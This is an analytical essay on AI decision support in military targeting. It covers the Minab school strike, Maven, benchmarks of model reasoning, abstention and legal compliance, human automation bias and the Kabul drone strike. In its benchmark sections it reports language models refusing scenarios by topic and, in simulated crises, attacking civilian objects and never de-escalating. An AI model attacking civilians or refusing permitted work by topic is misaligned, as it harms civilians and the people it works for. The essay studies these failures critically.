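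Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" IRGC cruise missile base. The images of separate walls and entrances are evidence against this. Even if the land still belonged to the IRGC, that would not by itself make a working school a military objective.

### Rules that stop at the weapon

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does little to address a failure like this. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including their built-in targeting functions, but does not set the same requirements for separate decision support software that helps staff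 assemble a list of targets.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision at Minab. If he is right, the strike could have met the directive's central requirement even though the person approving it had an outdated record. The law of war still applies to such decisions but does not specify how old a record may be or who must check it. The targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 might set such rules, but the text has not been published.

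The inquiry's report could answer several remaining questions, including whether anyone vetted the site and what Maven displayed to its users. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth have said they intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

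## Language models: does better reasoning remove the limit?

A classifier returns a category and a score. A large language model can also produce an argument, a list of the facts it relies on and requests for more information. The American military reportedly used one, Claude, in its campaign against Iran. Such a model might flag that a dirt road doesn't make a vehicle hostile, or that a target record is ten years old.

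Whether better reasoning would remove the limit depends on three abilities that people often group together as reasoning. The first is answering a question about cause and effect when the text supplies everything needed, which a model may be able to do. The second is inferring causes from field data, where nobody has written them down. The third is noticing that a needed fact is missing, the ability that might have mattered at Minab.

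### Causal questions stated in text

CLadder, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning in language models. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, explain how it works. A program fills in templates to produce each question. The text describes a small imaginary world, including which things affect which, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question. In that form, the dirt-road example would look like this:

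> The district affects both the road surface and whether a vehicle is hostile. The road surface does not affect whether a vehicle is hostile. On dirt roads, 90% of vehicles are hostile, and on paved roads 10% are. Would putting every vehicle on a dirt road increase the hostile share?

The answer is no. If the first two sentences were changed so that only the road surface affected hostility, the answer would be yes, even with the same percentages. Answering correctly therefore requires the description of what affects what, which researchers call a causal graph.

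Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions so that models were unlikely to have memorised them. They also tried CounterBench, a similar test from other researchers that uses abstract names.

| | CLadder, new questions | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 71.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning | 81.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
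| GPT-5.6 Sol, without extended reasoning | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The random forest, the same kind of program the NSA used in SKYNET, shows why high CLadder scores are hard to interpret. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, whether the first probability was larger than the second, and whether words like "increase" appeared. In many CLadder questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. New questions from the same templates contain the same pattern.

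Language models can learn such patterns too. Four smaller models scored between 52% and 64% before training, but all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder questions and above 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder are spread across the internet, so the commercial models may well have been trained on its questions too, though outsiders cannot check their training data.

When the researchers then deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely rely on surface patterns.

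That is good evidence that models can pass CLadder without causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that they don't reason causally at all. A careful student without the graph could assume the most typical one and still get most answers right. Some questions can also be answered without the numbers. For example, the paper's appendix describes a type of graph in which the effect is always zero, which a competent reasoner could see at once.

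The CounterBench scores are also puzzling. Every commercial model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. An old model and a much stronger new one normally score differently on any test that either can do, so the prompt, which asked for one-word answers, may have limited them all. Repeating the test without that restriction would help to settle this.

Another way to keep models from relying on memorisation is to rename the variables. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂ and left the rest of each question unchanged. This should not affect someone who reasons from the graph and the numbers. On questions about interventions, the average score of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and nine larger ones lost a similar amount. But these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Clarke and colleagues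 found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLadder's questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones. The newest models therefore seem to depend less on familiar words when they have time to reason.

Intelligence files are also much messier than these questions. *METER* (2026), which tested models on causal questions about a given passage, found that irrelevant details easily distracted them and that their answers often departed from the passage. Language models have scored very high on one kind of question, but too many shortcuts were available to tell how they did it. Current results don't rule out that the models can reason about causes.

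### When the data fit two stories

Even a perfect score on CLadder would not show that a model can solve the harder problem of working out the causal graph, because each question supplies the graph. Suppose a camera watches a road for 200 days and records a man on a motorbike on 100 of them. Roadside bombs explode on 60 of those days and on 20 of the 100 days when he is absent. These counts fit at least two explanations. He may be a lookout who tells the bombers when to act. Or he may sell fuel to drivers when supply convoys pass, which happens on the same 100 days, while the bombers wait for the convoys.

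| | He is a lookout | He sells fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Days with bombs, out of 100 when he appears | 60 | 60 |
| Days with bombs, out of 100 when he is absent | 20 | 20 |
| Expected days with bombs in the next 200 if he stays away | 40 | 80 |

The first two rows contain everything the camera recorded, and they are the same for both accounts. The last row differs because removing the man would prevent attacks only if he is a lookout. His role also largely decides whether he is a lawful target, since a lookout may be directly participating in hostilities and a fuel seller who serves passing drivers probably is not. Watching for 2,000 days would make the 60% and the 20% more certain but would not favour either account.

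Adding a record of the convoys would not help by itself, because the man and the convoys always appear together. An analyst would need some days when a convoy passed while the man was ill at home. Or soldiers could run an experiment, delaying him at a checkpoint on randomly chosen convoy days and counting the bombs. Without either, the analyst has to assume something the camera did not record, such as an informant's claim that the man has no phone. This limit applies to human analysts, old classifiers and any future model, because it comes from the data.

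Better reasoning can still help. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave around armies, so it might suggest that the man is a fuel seller to an analyst who had thought only of a lookout. It might also propose the checkpoint experiment. But the fact that fuel sellers often follow convoys doesn't establish what this man was doing.

Some uncertainty would remain even if the analyst knew the right causal explanation. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to tossing a fair coin. Thousands of tosses can show that heads comes up half the time, but they don't help to predict the next toss. A commander who asks where the enemy will move next faces some uncertainty of this kind.

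### Noticing that a fact is missing

A language model that cannot settle a question should say so or ask for the missing information. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it.

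The researchers gathered more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models. Most models did poorly on most of the datasets, and larger models did barely better than small ones. Two of the models had been trained further to reason step by step, and they were on average 24% worse at declining to answer than the versions without that training. Sometimes a model expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not in its final answer. A likely cause of the worse results is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a correct answer, so a model gets no reward for declining to give one.

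These were models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and o1. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found the same weakness in newer but fairly small open models. Part of the test used school maths problems with one necessary number removed. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" on every question. The models had to raise the problem themselves, although their instructions warned that information might be missing.

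The models had usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their written reasoning, but carried on reasoning. So the researchers trained four models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, and a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether something was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions came from the same collections, so the gain might be smaller on other questions. The study also left out the large commercial models, but it suggests that developers can correct much of this weakness through training.

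A model's stated confidence could also indicate which answers are doubtful, if it were well calibrated. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, earlier research found that larger models could estimate their chance of being right fairly well with a suitable prompt, but other studies found that such estimates transfer poorly to new tasks. Yu and Zhou found some useful information in the probabilities that models assign to their answers. On the intervention questions, when new names turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model's confidence fell two to five times as much as when the answer stayed right. An analyst could use such drops to decide which answers to check first.

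These tests mostly use questions with an obvious gap, such as a dosing question that omits the patient's weight. The Minab record had coordinates and a category, so nothing in it looked incomplete. A model would have had to flag the record because of its age alone. AbstentionBench comes closest to testing this, with questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. On those, models that answered more of the answerable questions correctly tended to be worse at abstaining.

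A better test for targeting would mix old records with current ones and count how often a model asked for a new image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that careful instructions made models abstain more, so telling a model to check every date might work. But an ordinary program can also check dates, and CNN's sources said that commanders had set aside date alerts before the Iran strikes. A language model would be more useful for judging whether the contents of two records contradict each other, if it can see both.

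### Putting models in command

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each describes a tactical situation that may raise a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military objective beside a protected building, and the model recommends what to do. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for grading the answers, and three language models applied them by majority vote.

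The table shows five of the nine models. "Constraints mentioned" is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that a model identified in its answers. "Constraints respected" is the share that its recommendations complied with.

| Model | Constraints mentioned | Constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
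| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that mentioned more constraints respected more of them, which suggests that most violations came from overlooking a constraint rather than knowingly ignoring it. The researchers also report that extended reasoning reduced violations, so better reasoning seems to help on this test.

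The small models matter because soldiers could run them on a laptop without a connection. On a laptop, they took about half a minute to answer, but the researchers had set a limit of five seconds for urgent decisions. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster cut its legal score from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still took 17 seconds on average. An army that tested a large model and then issued a compressed small one would learn very little from the test about the program its soldiers were using.

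The researchers also deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario. They report that performance collapsed, but asking about the missing facts doesn't raise a model's score on any of the benchmark's four main measures. The scores therefore show that the plans got worse, but not whether the models noticed that facts were missing. The refusals don't show this either, because the models seem to have been reacting to the topic rather than to a lack of evidence. The commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar.

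WARBENCH is a limited guide to real use. No officers took the test, so nobody knows whether a human staff would score above or below 92%. Claude, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek were also the three graders, so each helped to mark its own work, though the checklists limited their discretion. Most importantly, the original scenarios include the facts on which the legal question depends. If a scenario includes a hospital next to the target, the test measures whether the model takes the hospital into account, whereas at Minab the targeting record left out the school.

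*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested sequences of decisions instead of single ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played opposing states in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, choosing actions over several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a test that stopped after one decision would have missed this increase.

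Drinkall tested ordinary public models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models also acted as governments, whereas a staff officer might ask one only to summarise a file. The differences between models are still useful to a buyer, because choosing a supplier can also mean choosing how much risk to civilians to accept. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on military law and doctrine, and also found large differences in how well they followed the rules.

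*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models on an even broader task, playing opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash never chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the violence. This result is relevant to advice on strategy, but it is weak evidence about whether the same models could check a target record.

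### Whether the limits are permanent

Viveros Álvarez, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, argues on the Red Cross's law and policy blog that militaries should not rely on AI to support targeting. She calls the technology's risks and failings "a permanent fact". These systems recommend targets that resemble past data, but a battlefield produces endless situations that no laboratory can anticipate. If fighters misuse a school bus once, for example, a system might start to treat every school bus as a target.

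Some of this is less permanent than she suggests, because developers could test for the school-bus error and train against it. People also learn from past cases and meet situations their instructors never imagined, so the fact that a system will always make mistakes does not by itself show that people would do better without it.

Her argument about scale is stronger. AI can propose targets so quickly that even a low error rate puts many civilians at risk, and hurried reviewers tend to accept what it proposes. If analysts produce 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong, they make five mistakes. A system that produces 100 targets a day and gets 1% wrong makes 365 mistakes a year. Its error rate is a tenth of the analysts', but it causes 73 times as many errors if the army attacks everything on its list.

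Probasco and colleagues, most of them at Georgetown University, think commanders can reduce the risks. They ask whether a system has a clearly defined task, whether its data support its conclusions, and whether its operators understand its output. They find nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, but they worry about a product sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends orders to a drone. Nobody can test such a product on everything its users might ask, and its conversational style encourages them to ask for more.

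The related CSET report mostly recommends changes to how armies organise the work. Commanders should decide in advance when and where staff may use a system, operators involved in lethal decisions should pass an examination, and units should renew their certification regularly. Officers responsible for AI should record errors, as the services already do for accidents. These measures could also limit the problem of scale, because a commander can restrict the system to what reviewers have time to check. But they only work if commanders follow them when in a hurry, and the first day of the Iran campaign gives reason to doubt that they will.

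Probasco and colleagues also say that certainty is impossible, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether an army can make the remaining risk small enough to accept. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can answer this for military AI as a whole. The term covers facial recognition, drone swarms, logistics software and language models, and a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Wood and colleagues add that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on how and where people use the system than on the system itself.

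This approach fits the earlier cases. More varied training images might help a radar network but not a program that scores people by their phone records. A language model with access only to the old record would have had little chance of finding the Minab school. An army would therefore have to assess each combination of model, data and task, and reassess it when any of them changed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

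In February 2026, reliability became part of a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company's chief executive explained why in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not rule them out permanently. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

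The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who replied to Amodei on social media, accused him of wanting to control the US military personally. Michael objected to a company setting the limits, but did not address whether the models were reliable enough. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reports that the Pentagon had assured Amodei it did not want to use Claude in the ways he feared, but the two sides could not agree on the wording. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics, told the programme that international humanitarian law should set the limits, rather than either side.

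Amodei's claim is plausible on the published evidence. If Claude's 92% on WARBENCH carried over to a weapon, the weapon would break about one legal constraint in twelve with nobody to stop it. But he objected only to weapons that select and attack targets without a person. In the same statement, he wrote that the department already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis and other critical work. Anthropic sells that service, so it has a commercial reason to limit the objection to autonomous weapons. An error in an intelligence summary can also contribute to a strike if the officer who reads it has no time to open the original file.

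## Human reviewers: how often people catch the error

When officials answer questions about AI in targeting, they usually say that a person decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post that Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote during the Iran campaign: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, he wrote that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days. Both statements may be true, but human review is a safeguard only if reviewers catch enough of the machine's errors in the time they have.

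### Random advice from a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play drone operators. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures, one at a time for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The participants did not know that the robot's answers were random.

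| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a university laboratory | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last row covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed, about half the total. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Accuracy over all trials therefore fell to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, where random guessing would have given 50%. A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people still changed their minds 65.1% of the time when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

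Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, partly because the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and then disagreed with them half the time. But participants had little chance of discovering that its advice was worthless, because nobody told them which answers were right. If the robot had been as accurate as the people in the laboratory, and its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have disagreed with them whenever exactly one of the two was wrong, in 2 × 0.721 × 0.279 = 40% of trials. That is about five disagreements in 12 trials, compared with six for a random robot.

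The participants were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55%, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, but the participants were wrong to assume, without evidence, that the robot was one.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, but it still helps show what a reviewer needs. Participants could think for as long as they liked, and the robot stressed that the decision was theirs. However, the symbol was no longer visible, so they could check the robot's answer only against their memory.

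### Aircraft, knowledge of AI and West Point cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using a guide to wing and tail shapes. Either an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

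The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make an officer more inclined to accept its output than no training would. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, since half the advice was correct.

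Skill at the task seems to have mattered about as much. People who got every practice question right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so the study mainly measures how people treat advice on a task they can barely do.

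Trained crews should do better, but few researchers have tested military personnel. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) claims to offer the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the aircraft task. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates cover the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the answer.

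The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but a supplier could exploit this habit by exaggerating its testing.

Training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft when practising, with 77% correct against 52% for the public, but adjusting for this did not remove the difference in results. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

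The study also reports the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should follow it. It classifies 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice. These figures are probably too high. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and gives 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about 44% of them, would produce about 520 trials with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with them. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the paper's count of 1,592. The totals therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person, and many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer.

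Cadets are still students, while experienced crews know their sensors, can ask a colleague for a second look, and have seen their equipment fail. But those crews also work tired, under orders and sometimes under attack. Experience with reliable software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen a program identify 200 targets correctly may therefore be poorly prepared to catch its first mistake.

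In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a program could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But their stated reasons don't show how often they would catch an error, since someone who doubts that a program can understand morality may still trust it to identify a truck.

### What makes a review useful

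A reviewer improves a target list only by rejecting wrong targets at a higher rate than correct ones. In the hypothetical example below, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets removed | Correct targets removed | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Sees only the software's summary and rejects one in ten | 10 | 90 | 90% |
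| Checks against separate evidence | 60 | 45 | 96% |

The second reviewer stops 100 strikes, but the list is no more accurate than before. A summary gives a label, a score and perhaps some reasons. If the software has made a confident mistake, its summary of a wrong target looks like its summary of a correct one, so the reviewer can't tell which to reject. Rejecting the targets with the lowest scores helps if the scores are well calibrated, but a higher threshold in the software would do the same.

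The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the error. To catch a shortcut, a reviewer needs the original image and some idea of where the software tends to fail. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an encouraging example from the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that helped develop the Maven Smart System. Its soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. To catch a stale label, a reviewer needs the date of the record and a newer or separate source. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the software to flag bad data for them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of the same habit, in which people stop cross-checking because they assume the system already does it.

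Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive AI advice, or giving the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. They may not be enough for targeting, because participants in both the robot and the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they received any advice, and many still changed it. Committing to an answer first helps most when the person can go back to the evidence to settle a disagreement with the advice.

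Reviewers also need time to look at that evidence, which Lavender's reviewers did not have if they spent 20 seconds on each name. And they need the authority to refuse. Refusing is harder in a headquarters than in an experiment because it holds up an operation that superiors want, and the reviewer may have only a vague doubt to offer as a reason. An army could test its reviews by adding a few proposals with known faults to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers stop.

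### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The most widely quoted measure of Maven's success is about staffing. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

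This figure measures throughput, the amount of work a team completes in a given time. Probasco publishes no error rate for either team, so the figure doesn't show whether the 20 made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000. The corps developed the system through exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, where a wrong decision harms no civilians. The two staff counts may also not be comparable, because at least 21 companies helped build the system and the 20 people in the cell don't include their engineers.

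Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds. That might be enough time to confirm that a column in open country is made up of tanks, but it would not be enough to find out whether a former barracks is now a clinic.

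The software does save some effort that required no judgement, such as copying coordinates from one program to another, and this also prevents copying errors. A commander could use the time saved to check targets more thoroughly or to attack more of them. Early reports from Iran suggest that the time went to attacking more targets. More than 1,000 were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before, though this is again a measure of throughput.

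It is also unknown whether 2,000 people made better decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 as mistakes that militaries made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Reviewers who catch few of a machine's errors may also make many errors of their own when they work without a machine.

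### Eight hours watching a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other people. Seven of the dead were children, three of them aged three or under, according to names and ages published by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at the airport. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. A team based in Qatar followed the car around Kabul, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The Intercept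 (2021) reports that Ahmadi was under surveillance for eight hours.

Ahmadi was doing an ordinary day's work, but his movements could also be read as preparation for a bombing. Truthout, drawing on military documents obtained by the New York Times, reports that analysts wrongly concluded that a package loaded into the car contained explosives. NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023) says Ahmadi was carrying water containers, which the Americans mistook for explosives.

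Each observation was consistent with a bomber, but it was weak evidence if innocent people often do the same thing. Suppose a city has 5,000 innocent white Corollas and one that belongs to an attacker. If one in 100 of the innocent cars stops at a suspicious address that day, and a fifth of those 50 drivers load something heavy, ten innocent cars fit the description. The attacker does both, so eleven cars fit in total, and each has about a 9% chance of being the attacker's. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may have been more incriminating. But the analysts could not have learned the real ones from the drone video, because watching one car for eight hours does not show how many others would have looked just as suspicious.

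Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his investigation included interviews with 29 people and that the full report is classified. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. He also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, according to Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

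Said defended the strike team partly by pointing to how little time it had. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him as saying that he had "the luxury of time" to study the data for weeks, while the team had to decide within hours. He also knew how the strike had ended, which made the important details easier to find. But Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Washington Examiner that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

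Said repeatedly advised against drawing wider conclusions from a strike he considered "very unique", carried out in a hurry and under threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises profound questions about the whole drone programme's methods. One strike cannot show how often such errors happen, but short deadlines and serious threats are common in war, and the mistake did not depend on the withdrawal from Kabul.

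None of the published findings attributes the error to an AI recommendation. People treated a car's colour, a stop and a heavy load as signs of an attack because those things would accompany one, which is the same kind of error a classifier can make. Having a person in charge did not prevent it, because people had formed the suspicion themselves and then judged each new observation in light of it. A second team that had not heard about the Corolla might have described the same video differently.

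### Software that looks for civilians

The Kabul strike also provides some of the best evidence that AI could reduce civilian harm. Signs of children were in the data before the launch, but the people watching missed them or did not act on them. A program that searches every frame for people does not get tired or become absorbed in the driver. In Somalia, Maven found a person in the bushes whom human screeners had missed, and Palantir's new checks on old records might find schools like the one in Minab. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that studies of past civilian harm have identified ways AI tools could help prevent it. They also say that the tools could increase it, and that the net effect will depend largely on how well leaders carry out and supervise the work.

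This shows the idea is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of lives saved. A warning about a child would also have had to reach someone who could stop the launch within two minutes, and it would not have corrected the mistake about the driver.

A warning helps only if people act on it, and they sometimes overlook correct information from a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The effect of protective software therefore depends on who can stop a strike. Suppose that, among 100 civilian sites wrongly listed as targets, a human reviewer alone misses 20, software alone misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated.

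| Rule for stopping a strike | Civilian sites still attacked, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The reviewer alone decides | 20 |
| The software alone decides | 10 |
| An objection from either is enough | 2 |
| Both must object | 28 |

The same software can cut the number of mistaken attacks from 20 to two or raise it to 28, depending on the rule for stopping a strike. An army adopts something close to the rule in the last row if commanders dismiss the software's alerts unless an analyst agrees, while analysts withdraw their own doubts when the software shows no alert. Allowing either the reviewer or the software to stop a strike also blocks more strikes on genuine military targets. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of these targets and the software to 10%, together they will block about 14.5%. The figure of two holds only if the reviewer and the software do not rely on the same outdated record.

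Separate error rates for people and machines are not enough to predict how they will perform together. The Pentagon figures reported in 2024 cover how well human analysts and Maven each identify objects. They don't cover analysts using Maven, or civilians wrongly marked as targets. To fill this gap, researchers would need to give the same cases, with the same time limit, to trained crews working alone, the software alone, and crews using the software. They would then count both the civilians each would have attacked and the real threats each would have let go.

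The American military has the material for such a test. It could use recordings of past operations whose outcomes it now knows, including the hours of video of Ahmadi's car, and mix them with recordings of people who really were preparing attacks. The test would need crews who did not recognise the cases.
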